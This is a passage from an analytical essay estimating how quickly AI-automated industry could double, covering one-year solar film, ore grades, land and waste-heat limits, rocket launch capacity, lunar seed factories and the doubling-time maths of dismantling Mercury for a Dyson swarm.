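Binder accepts that four hours of storage won't carry a power grid through the night, so the solar rates are probably too high. This also affects the estimate of one to two years for the first doublings. That estimate rests on a calculation in which doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel lowered the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. A full switch to solar and batteries lowers it to 0.45, which makes each doubling take about one and a half times as long as at 0.70. Once fossil fuels become scarce, two years looks more realistic than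 one unless solar technology improves.

### A power system that lasts one year

Solar technology could improve a great deal. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy needed to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last decades outdoors. Such durability is of little use in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designed a power system to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers spread over fields than a glass module. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, it receives an average of 200 watts over day and night and converts a quarter of that to electricity. Losses from dust, heat and wiring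 reduce this by a fifth, to 40 watts. At that rate, the panel generates as much energy as it took to make in 1.2 days.

Delivering the power takes far more energy than making the panel. For a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, Binder estimated the energy needed per watt of delivered power:

| Component | Megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 |
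| Batteries | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

The payback time is then 10.4 days. Leaving out the batteries raises it to 12.3 days, because the line must be thick enough for the midday peak but carries nothing at night. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the iron react with air. They lose 45% of the energy they store. Lithium-ion batteries lose only 10% to 15%, but they need roughly ten times as much material.

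Delays reduce the growth rate further, because materials spend time in furnaces and refineries before the finished plant delivers any power. In this design, the average wait is only 2.4 days, which lowers the maximum growth rate from 35 to 29 per year. Transport could easily take longer. Most of the energy passes through two or three transport stages between the mine and the solar field, so each extra day per stage delays it by two or three days.

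So far, the calculation treats the factories as free. To include them, Binder added a term that rises with growth:

**λ × (T + Cλ) = 1**

T, the payback time without counting factories, is 10.4 days. Binder estimated C, which measures the energy tied up in factories, at 154 days squared. When the economy grows faster, its average factory is younger and has made fewer products to cover the energy spent building it. Solving for λ gives 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Including delays in the supply chain and factory construction raises the doubling time to 16 days.

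Binder tried four designs, each with or without storage and with or without a long power line. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even when every transport stage took 12 days.

The factory figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Claude worked out the lightest plant that could do each job and how long robots would need to build it, usually two to three weeks. Most of these plants tie up between a sixth as much energy as their present-day counterparts and the same amount, but the delivery vehicles tie up only a nineteenth as much as today's trucking industry. The conclusion that power supply could double within weeks doesn't depend on these lighter factories, however, because Binder also ran the calculation with today's factories and got a doubling time of 32 days.

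It depends on parts that nobody has yet used at scale. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder's panels must manage about 25% outdoors for a year. One of the battery's catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours and would need to last a year (8,760 hours). AI could propose better materials quickly, but showing that a film survives a year of weather might take most of a year. The tests could run during the start-up period, in which case they might not add to the delay.

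Even if the power system doubled in weeks, machine tools and steel would still limit industry to doubling every five or six months. The main benefit of the new panels would be avoiding the 17-month doubling time that today's solar plants imply.

### Mining poorer ore

Faster growth also means mining poorer ore. The copper ore mined in 1900 averaged about 2% copper, and today the average is about 0.5%. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine has to dig and crush for each tonne of metal, so the mine needs roughly twice the equipment.

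Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's capital with today's methods would therefore require mining about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew:

| Metal | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
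| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Binder considers a two- to threefold rise realistic for copper and nickel over the first several doublings. This lowers the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 per year, because mining is a small part of the supply chain for new capital. Most of the metal in a fast-growing economy is steel, and iron ore is plentiful.

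But the estimates stop at a tenfold increase, which is only 3.3 doublings. After seven doublings, an economy that used copper as today's does would have needed about 100 billion tonnes. All the world's copper deposits, including undiscovered ones, may hold five to six billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Extracting it would mean chemically breaking down the surrounding rock, which Binder says could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy can't get through seven doublings by mining ever poorer copper ore, so it has to use much less copper.

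Aluminium can replace most of the copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30% larger than those with copper. Aluminium makes up roughly 8% of Earth's crust, and although smelting it takes a lot of electricity, an industry with abundant solar power could supply that.

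### Materials for the panels

Binder's power system is already sparing with copper. It uses less than a million tonnes per terawatt, compared with about 40 million for the whole of today's economy, although the machines that use the power would need copper too. Some rarer elements run short sooner. The table gives the requirements in millions of tonnes, next to reserves, which are deposits that miners could work profitably today:

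| Element | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | 6 petawatts | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.2 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |

A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 terawatts. The three columns are 2.3, 5.6 and 8.2 doublings away from today's energy supply.

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves before the system reaches 100 terawatts. Factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks that panels without caesium should be possible. Tin becomes a problem at around 1 petawatt, and copper only when panels cover most of the land. Nickel looks likely to run short before copper, since the system would use up the reserves at about half a petawatt and the known land resources of at least 350 million tonnes before 2 petawatts. Metal-rich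 nodules on one part of the Pacific seabed hold another 270 million tonnes of nickel, but nobody was mining them commercially as of 2025. Using batteries with different electrodes would probably be better than mining the nodules.

Recycling becomes important as growth slows. While the system doubles every few weeks, worn-out panels are a tiny fraction of the total. Once growth stops, a system whose equipment lasts one year has to replace its entire mass every year. At 6 petawatts, that would take over five billion tonnes of copper a year, so nearly all the copper would have to come from old equipment.

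None of these shortages sets a firm limit on the number of doublings, because each scarce material has a plausible substitute. The shortages could still lengthen some doublings, since a substitute has to be developed and needs its own factories. It would help to identify them before building, for example, a panel industry that depends on caesium.

### Land

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Covering all of it with solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre would produce about 6 petawatts, which is 300 times today's energy supply, or about eight doublings. This estimate is somewhat high, because 40 watts is the output at a sunny site and much of the land is in cloudy or polar regions. Panels on the sea could add more.

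Early doublings would take up little land. Producing 100 terawatts would require 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. But 1 petawatt would require an area the size of North America, and landowners there could resist. The last few doublings would compete with farms, forests and cities, so political limits might stop growth on land at five or six doublings, well before physical limits would.

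Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, give a higher estimate, that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings. They set aside human constraints, and reaching that level, 60 petawatts, would require covering much of the ocean or using far more efficient panels.

### Waste heat

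Fusion or fission could supply power without taking up so much land. Fusion would have plenty of fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the deuterium in the oceans could release 1.6 × 10^31 joules, enough to supply 3 petawatts for more than 150 million years. But nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space.

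Suppose industry released 3 petawatts of heat. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so this would add

**3 × 10^15 ÷ (5.1 × 10^14) = 5.9 watts per square metre**

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added at 2.7. Waste heat would go from being negligible to adding more than twice as much as those gases do now. They estimate the resulting temperature rise with a simple energy balance:

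**warming = T × ((1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1)**

Here T is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, Q is the added heat per square metre, S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight that Earth reflects, 30%. If Q is 5.9 watts per square metre, the warming is about 1.8°C.

Balbi and Lingam warn that this is probably too low, because the formula leaves out further changes in the climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and is likely to warm Earth by about 3°C after feedbacks such as increased water vapour have taken effect. At the same ratio, 5.9 watts per square metre would warm Earth by between 4 and 5°C. The oceans would take many years to warm fully, so a few years at this level would do less harm than staying there.

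Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from sunlight that the darker panels absorb but the ground would have reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam calculated that perfectly efficient panels would add at most 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, compared with at least one joule for nuclear power or fossil fuels.

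Real panels are less efficient, so they add much more heat for the same electricity. A black panel that converts 25% of the sunlight it receives, on bright desert that would have reflected 30%, adds 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 joules of heat per joule of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases three joules per joule of electricity, including the heat from using it. To produce 3 petawatts of electricity, these panels would add about 7 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface, and the nuclear plants about 18. On darker ground, the panels would add less. Solar is still the better choice for a hot planet, but its advantage is closer to a factor of two or three than to the ideal figure.

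Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12°C could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. By their formula, this much warming would take about 10 and 22 petawatts of added heat respectively, nine and ten doublings above today's energy supply. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) gives the same 22 petawatts for 12°C and about 12 petawatts for 7°C. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman likewise suggested that harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, some 10 to 20 petawatts, would come close to the most the planet could sustain. He considers waste heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

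Nachtrieb and Smith considered more extreme limits. Their figures imply 13 doublings until energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth, and a little over 14 until waste heat brings the surface to 100°C. The second figure leaves out the greenhouse effect, and the Balbi and Lingam formula gives about 13 and a half instead. No society that cared about its own survival would approach either limit, but even tolerating extreme heat would add few doublings, since going from 6°C of warming to a surface at 100°C takes only about four and a half.

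Industry could offset some of the heat, for instance by covering other land with reflective material or shading the planet from space. These measures would have to grow as fast as industry did. A sunshade that halved the heating would allow industry to double one more time.

### Which launches fit on Earth

Energy supply on Earth could double about six to eight more times with some care for the people living here. That is enough for the Starshot flyby and for the small replicators that need no growth in energy supply.

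The 35-tonne probe is a borderline case. If the launch may use only 1% of a year's energy, society would need a total supply of about 3,100 terawatts, which would mean covering half of all land with solar panels. If society devoted 10% of its energy to the launch for a year, 310 terawatts would be enough. That is about four doublings from today's total energy supply, or six and a half from today's electricity use, and the panels would cover an area the size of Australia. The launch could therefore happen without much industry in space if society were willing to commit that much energy and the fission rocket worked as well as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. With the less efficient rocket, the same probe would need about seven more doublings, and no plausible share of Earth's energy would be enough.

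Launching the 500-tonne replicator would take more industrial growth than Earth can support under the 1% budget. Even at 20% of light speed, it needs nearly 16 doublings, at least seven of them in space. At half the speed of light with fission braking, it needs 31, at least 23 of them in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth, enough for about 31 further doublings.

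## Lifting the first factories off Earth

The heavier launch targets require industry to grow in space, where it would start far smaller than on Earth because rockets can carry only a little machinery at first. If they lift 1,000 tonnes and each kilogram supplies one kilowatt, space industry starts with one gigawatt, about 14 doublings below today's world energy supply. On the 1% budget, launching the 500-tonne replicator at 20% of light speed would then take 30 doublings, compared with 16 if growth started from today's world supply. Lifting more machinery would reduce the number of doublings needed.

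These doublings can happen at the same time as those on Earth. The seed, meaning the first factories, robots and power supply sent into space, could leave during the start-up period if somebody had a reason to pay for it that early. Rivalry between countries might be one reason. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country that dominated the rest of the solar system would dominate economically.

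### What rockets can lift now

SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, according to its stock market listing filing, *S-1/A* (2026). The Russian-language article *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026) reports that, by its third-quarter results, SpaceX had made 113 launches in 2026 and put 1,517 tonnes into orbit. At that pace it would launch about 2,000 tonnes a year, so the world total is probably below 2,500 tonnes.

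Almost all of this went up on the Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX designed the current version of its much larger Starship to carry 100 tonnes to low orbit, and wants later versions to carry 200. Starship has so far carried about half its design load. On 28 September 2026, it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 satellites of roughly two tonnes each, according to Space.com's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*. It carried another 26 on 13 November. The launch tower caught the returning upper stage the next day, but the booster had exploded over the Gulf, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). SpaceX had not yet refuelled a Starship in orbit, which its Moon lander requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

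Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants 10,000 Starship flights a year by 2030. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, half of all orbital launches worldwide. At 100 tonnes each, 10,000 flights would lift a million tonnes a year, nine doublings above SpaceX's present rate. The company says it would need about that much to put 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit annually. Supplying enough fuel and water on the ground could be a problem. Each launch takes the equivalent of 244 tanker trucks of natural gas and about a million gallons of water, according to Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. At 10,000 flights a year, that would be nearly 6,700 truckloads of gas a day.

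SpaceX cites a NASA estimate that the first Falcon 9 cut the price of reaching orbit from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $2,700. It aims for Starship to cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 or less, but the website New Space Economy notes that the filing gives no verified cost per kilogram for Starship.

SpaceX also plans to build industry on the Moon, including factories that make AI satellites, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow*, and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that would throw cargo into space without rockets. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Musk presented the satellite factories to investors in August 2026. But SpaceX warns in the filing that some of its projects depend on technologies that don't exist, and that their timelines may be impossible to determine.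 The plans are therefore better evidence of what a company would try than of when it would succeed.

### Lifting collectors or growing them

The 35-tonne probe gives a sense of the scale. Its launcher uses 9.7 × 10^20 joules. Collectors that gather this energy over a year must supply

**9.7 × 10^20 joules ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = 31 terawatts**

Assuming they weigh one kilogram per kilowatt, their total mass is 31 million tonnes, which would take 310,000 flights of 100 tonnes each to lift. At ten thousand flights a year, that would take 31 years. The flights would cost $5.7 trillion at Starship's target price and $84 trillion at $2,700 per kilogram.

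The alternative is to send a 1,000-tonne seed that grows from local material. Assuming it can make every part it needs, the count is

**log2 (31,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 15 doublings**

With yearly doublings, this takes 15 years, or 16 if half the final mass has to be factories instead of collectors. Landing a kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four kilograms to low Earth orbit, so the seed needs only 40 flights.

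Doubling the lifted mass saves one doubling time in space. If space industry doubles every year, lifting a second 1,000 tonnes takes 40 more flights and saves a year. Saving a second year takes another 80 flights, and saving a tenth takes about 20,000 more. If space industry doubled every month, each doubling of the lifted mass would save only a month, and the extra flights might take longer than that.

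In practice, the rockets would keep flying while the seed grew. If r tonnes arrive each year and space industry grows at a rate λ, it reaches a mass M after

**t = ln(1 + λM ÷ r) ÷ λ**

This is the same equation as for converting an economy, with deliveries from Earth in place of investment. The table gives the time in years to reach 31 million tonnes on the Moon:

| Mass landed per year | No growth in space | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
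|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes (SpaceX's whole present capacity) | 62,000 | 29 | 15 |
| 25,000 tonnes (1,000 Starship flights) | 1,240 | 18 | 9.7 |
| 250,000 tonnes (10,000 flights) | 124 | 11 | 6.4 |

If industry doubles every year, a rocket fleet 500 times larger than today's saves nine years. Halving the doubling time to six months saves more, almost 14 years, even with today's fleet.

The "no growth" column somewhat understates what rockets could lift, because automated factories could multiply rockets too. If the mass lifted each year doubled annually from today's 2,000 tonnes, rockets would carry 31 million tonnes to low orbit within 13 and a half years, without any factory in space. Whether the doubling happens in a rocket plant on Earth or a collector plant on the Moon makes little difference if both double equally fast. But by the end, Starships would be making almost 600 flights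 a day. Lifting everything from Earth becomes impractical for heavier interstellar payloads. Launching the 500-tonne replicator at 20% of light speed would take about 10 petawatts for a year, and lifting the collectors to supply that power would take nearly 100 million flights.

The assumed mass per kilowatt matters much more for lifting than for growing:

| Kilograms per kilowatt | Collector mass | Flights of 100 tonnes | Doublings from a 1,000-tonne seed |
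|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 million tonnes | 3.1 million | 18.2 |
| 2 | 62 million tonnes | 620,000 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 31 million tonnes | 310,000 | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 9 million tonnes | 93,000 | 13.2 |

SpaceX's planned AI satellites are just under 10, but that includes the computers. Binder's plastic solar film would be about 0.3 in full sunlight above the atmosphere, not counting struts and cables. Binder designed the film for deserts, where it wouldn't have to withstand space radiation.

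None of these figures includes energy storage, which would be impractically heavy as well as expensive. Storing the energy for one launch would take 1.3 trillion tonnes of batteries at 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, over 40,000 times the mass of the collectors. Without storage, a launcher that delivered all the energy in one day instead of a year would need 365 times as many collectors, which adds eight and a half doublings.

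### Beaming power from Earth

Power stations on Earth could avoid much of the lifting by sending energy up as microwaves or laser light. If half got through, supplying 31 terawatts in space would take 62 terawatts on the ground. That is three times today's world energy supply, but only a fifth of what Earth would produce after four doublings. If output doubled every year, the power could be ready in about four years instead of 15.

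The receivers would still have to be launched. At an illustrative 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh about three million tonnes, which would take three years to launch at the rate Musk hopes for. Lasers that pushed the probe directly, as in Breakthrough Starshot, would need no receivers apart from the probe's own sail. Beaming therefore looks like the quicker route for the 35-tonne probe. It wouldn't work for the 500-tonne replicator, which would need 10 petawatts, more than solar panels on all of Earth's land could produce.

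### Two older plans for lunar factories

The idea of a seed factory that grows on the Moon goes back to a 1980 NASA summer study. A chapter of its report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton factory that was assumed to copy itself in one year. It would have used local materials and established processing techniques, and it included 12 tons of paving robots, 4.4 tons of mining robots and 4 tons of assembly and repair robots.

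Freitas and Merkle recount a calculation of how much faster a plant could make solar cells on the Moon if it could copy itself. The goal was a million tons of cells, enough for 500 gigawatts at about two kilograms per kilowatt. A 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years. One that started at the same size but doubled every year could multiply for 12 years and then make all the cells in about a year and a half.

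A later plan, proposed by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (first published in 2013), starts much smaller, with 7.7 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon. These machines would build cruder, heavier ones out of poor alloys, and each generation would improve on the last, much as industry on Earth has since the 1700s. Earth would send between 12 and 41 tonnes in total over about 20 years. Sending 12 tonnes would leave the Moon with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, while sending 41 would leave it with 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots.

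Most of the imports would be electronics. Earth would first supply complete machines, then boxes of electronics, and later only the chips. The third generation would make 90% of its electronics on the Moon, and the sixth would make all of them. Metzger and colleagues found that without local chip-making, the mass launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry. The NASA study hadn't attempted complete independence, partly because chip-making equipment is heavy.

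The plan's growth rate depends heavily on how fast 3D printers can make parts. Commercial printers at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, which would have stretched each generation from two years to as many as ten. Metzger and colleagues assumed about 0.5 kilograms an hour and suggested casting metal parts in printed moulds to go faster. They also projected that the finished industry would triple every year, doubling every seven to eight months, and overtake US energy use within 11 more years. They extrapolated that rate from a simple spreadsheet, so it is weak evidence about how fast real lunar factories could grow.

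Metzger and colleagues planned to start small because launches then cost around $10,000 per kilogram. Their 41 tonnes would now take two Starship flights at the design payload, or four at the payload flown so far, plus whatever refueling and landing require. A seed could therefore weigh 1,000 tonnes and consist of good machines from the start. Starting with 1,000 tonnes instead of 7.7 saves seven doublings. They also relied on people to operate the early robots from Earth, despite a signal delay of about two and a half seconds, and expected human-level robots by 2050. Transformative AI would remove the need for these operators. But nobody has run even a small factory on the Moon, so the time a seed needs to copy itself there is still a guess.

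### Travel times

The Moon's polar ice is limited, so Metzger and colleagues wanted to move the centre of industry to the asteroid belt. Six spacecraft would carry a 72-tonne seed there, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant. The new industry would start nine doublings behind a lunar industry of 40,000 tonnes. Every move to another world causes a setback like this unless the old industry can send a great deal of equipment.

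Travel also takes time, and more industry does little to shorten it. Between two circular orbits around the Sun, the usual fuel-saving route takes

**trip time in years = ½ × ((r₁ + r₂) ÷ 2)^1.5**

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1. Mercury is at 0.39, so the trip takes three and a half months. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, is at 2.77, and the trip takes 15 and a half months. Faster routes exist but need more propellant. Past probes to Mercury took years, because they saved fuel by flying past other planets on the way.

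Cargo bound for Mars also has to wait until the planets line up. In NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, Musk gives this as the reason for building on the Moon first. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while ships to Mars can leave only every 26 months and take six months.

If every new machine needs a part from another world, the journey acts like a construction lag. The lag equation then gives these doubling times, counting the average wait as half the interval between departures:

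| Parts travel between Earth and | Average wait plus trip | Doubling time, if 12 months without travel | Doubling time, if 1 month without travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 7 days | 12 months | 1.1 months |
| Mercury | 5 months | 15 months | 3.2 months |
| Mars | 19 months | 22 months | 6.8 months |
| Ceres | 23 months | 24 months | 7.8 months |

Travel to the Moon hardly matters. Trade with Mercury slows yearly doublings by about a quarter but makes monthly ones impossible.

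As with slow chip plants, ordering early helps only when growth is slow. Suppose 1% of a machine's value comes from Ceres. In an industry that doubles every year, parts in transit raise that share to about 4% of all capital, which is manageable. In one that doubles every month, 23 doublings pass during the wait and the journey, so the parts would have to be ordered when the industry was almost ten million times smaller. Earth could send supplies ahead of demand for a while because its industry is so much larger. After that, factories that double within weeks would have to get all their supplies from one world and its immediate surroundings. Moving a seed from the Moon to Mercury also takes months, but it adds that delay only once.

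## Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury

Mercury is the usual choice of raw material for a Dyson swarm. Sunlight there is nearly seven times as intense as at Earth's distance, there is no atmosphere to slow cargo launched by a mass driver, and the planet contains 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms of rock and metal. Armstrong and Sandberg published the best-known timetable for taking it apart. In their model, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.

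The 85-day estimate is less certain than it might seem, because it depends heavily on how long collectors take to make and sets no limit on the heat the work would release on Mercury.

### The first five years

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules. Half the material is suitable for collectors, and turning it into collectors in the right orbits takes five years. For the first square kilometre, this gives:

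- The panels receive 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver 3 gigawatts of power.
- The launcher gets 0.3 gigawatts, which over five years adds up to 4.7 × 10^16 joules.
- That is enough to lift 5.3 million tonnes.
- Half of this, 2.6 million tonnes, becomes collectors. At their average of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, these cover about 670 square kilometres.

Each new square kilometre then produces another 670 in its first five years, so two rounds turn one square kilometre into hundreds of thousands.

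The energy budget looks generous, with about 160 megajoules to process each usable kilogram, roughly four times what Binder's plastic solar film needs. The machinery is harder to believe, because lifting 5.3 million tonnes in five years means launching 2,900 tonnes a day, more than SpaceX now puts into orbit in a year. A mine and a mass driver of that size would have to stand next to the first square kilometre of panels and multiply as fast as the collectors do. The timetable leaves out the time and material this would take, as well as the Mercurian night, which would set the first panels back by a doubling or two.

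### Five years is a lag

The five-year construction time is not the doubling time, though people often take it to be. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about who might come to control the solar system, calls the construction time "essentially the doubling time" in a comment from its author. At that rate, the collectors would double only about six times in 31 years, turning one square kilometre into about 75, while a full swarm needs 4.2 × 10^16. The same post also has the collector area growing 80-fold in four years, which means a doubling every seven to eight months.

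The five years are a construction lag, so the lag equation from the discussion of automated industry applies:

**λ = g × e^(−λL)**

Here g is 670 ÷ 5 = 134 per year and L is five years. The solution is a growth rate of 0.98 per year, or a doubling time of 8.5 months. If all the lifted material were usable, g would be twice as high and the doubling time would fall to 7.6 months.

The published 31 years fits the shorter figure better. That period ends when the last rock leaves Mercury, and the last collectors would need up to five more years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. Over 55 doublings, that averages a little under eight months per doubling.

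The misreading matters when people adjust the timetable for faster technology. Someone who believes that the collectors double every five years might expect six-month doublings to cut the 31 years to three. But 55 doublings of six months each take more than 27 years. To finish much sooner, builders would have to shorten the lag:

| Construction lag | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
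| 5 years | 8.5 months | 39 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 11 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.8 years |
| None | 2 days | 3.4 months |

Shortening the lag by a factor of 60 makes growth only about 22 times faster, because a collector still has to run for 2.7 days to lift the material for its replacement.

The same confusion can make the wait look too long. The source notes for Kurzgesagt's *Dyson Sphere*, a popular science video, count about 60 doublings from one square kilometre and conclude that the swarm could be built in a decade if a collector takes a month to build. The underlying calculation multiplies 60 by one month to get five years, which treats the build time as the doubling time. With a one-month build time, the collectors alone would need less than two years.

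The lower rows of the table are still too optimistic, because they assume that only the collectors have to multiply. If the mines, refineries and mass drivers doubled once a year, 55 doublings would take 55 years, however quickly the collectors were built. The 55 doublings would take between four and a half and 14 years at one to three months each, the minimum that seemed reasonable for industry without nanotechnology. Armstrong and Sandberg's doubling time of about eight months is close to what Binder expects of an industry that has rebuilt itself around robots. The match is partly luck, because they assume very slow construction but leave out the effort of making the machinery, and the two roughly cancel out.

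### Starting with a million tonnes

A commenter on the forum post suggested starting instead with a colony of a million tonnes (10^9 kilograms). Mercury weighs roughly 10^23 kilograms, so the colony would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to match it, which takes 46.5 doublings. If the colony doubled every month, it could take the planet apart in about four years.

The arithmetic is right, and the estimate improves on Armstrong and Sandberg's in one respect by counting the mass of the whole colony, so the growth of its factories is included. But it assumes the colony doubles every month, which is at the fast end of what seems possible. At three months per doubling, the same growth takes almost 12 years, and at one year per doubling, it takes 46 years.

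Lifting the million tonnes to low Earth orbit would take 10,000 Starship flights, or a full year at the rate Musk hopes to reach. Sending them on to Mercury would take many more flights to carry the propellant. A 1,000-tonne seed could instead grow to a million tonnes on Mercury in ten more doublings. If the colony doubled every month, growing it there would be faster than shipping it all from Earth.

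Forecasters doubt that construction of a Dyson swarm would start soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a forecast of 0.3% from 46 users in November 2025. A low probability makes sense if converting today's economy takes three to ten years. But the forecast is about when construction begins, so it is little evidence of how long the swarm would then take to build.

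### The heat objection

The commenter set aside waste heat, which Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable also leaves out. Launchers and power receivers lose some of their energy as heat, and Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In 1999, Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis inspired this part of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, claimed that dismantling Mercury would take about 11 days. Leitl (1999), in the mailing-list post *SPACE*, replied that the surface was already hot for machines and that a little more incoming power would make it intolerable.

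The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* works out the limit. A surface at temperature T, in kelvin, radiates

**power = 5.67 × 10^−8 × area × T^4**

with the area in square metres and the power in watts. Mercury's surface covers 7.5 × 10^13 square metres. If the Sun's entire output ended up there as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it all away.

Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The essay assumes that each joule of lifting releases another joule as heat on the planet. The result depends strongly on this ratio, so the table also gives the time for a launch system that wastes only a tenth of the power it receives:

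| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Time if half the power becomes heat | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,500 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 years | 93 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years | 18 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 53 years | 6 years |

Aluminium melts below 1,000 K. The rock and iron that make up Mercury melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant materials known, melts at about 4,000 K. In the lower rows, the planet's surface would therefore be too hot for any machine to stand on. Each of the times should also be two-thirds longer, assuming constant density, because the planet's surface shrinks as the work goes on.

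The times would be far longer if the refineries were also on the surface. In Armstrong and Sandberg's budget, nine-tenths of the power goes into processing or losses, and releasing all of that power on Mercury would increase the time in the first row to about 120,000 years. They suggest refining the material in orbit, which avoids most of this delay.

The objection seems correct. Launchers that stand on Mercury's surface and lose half their power as heat can't dismantle the planet in 31 years. But the heat limit affects only the last part of the timetable. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a surface at 1,000 K can support about 34 of the 55 doublings. After that, growth changes from exponential to linear, and the launchers could lift 470 million tonnes every second.

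### Thinner collectors

A swarm doesn't need most of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre corresponds to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, about 500 times thicker than the film they considered most likely.

Collectors could be lighter still. A perfect mirror weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre could hover without orbiting, because the pressure of sunlight would balance the Sun's gravity. According to the archived encyclopedia article *Dyson sphere*, a complete shell of such mirrors at Earth's distance would weigh about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, roughly as much as Pallas, one of the largest asteroids. However, the lightest carbon-fibre sail material the article lists weighs three grams per square metre, which is too heavy to hover even without a payload.

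Lighter collectors shorten the heat-limited time almost in proportion. The table assumes a swarm at Mercury's distance, a surface at 1,000 K, half the power wasted and half the lifted material usable:

| Collector | Grams per square metre | Swarm mass (kg) | Time to lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-millimetre iron | 3,920 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 13,500 years |
| Thousandth-of-a-millimetre iron | 7.9 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 45 years |
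| Carbon-fibre sail material | 3 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 17 years |
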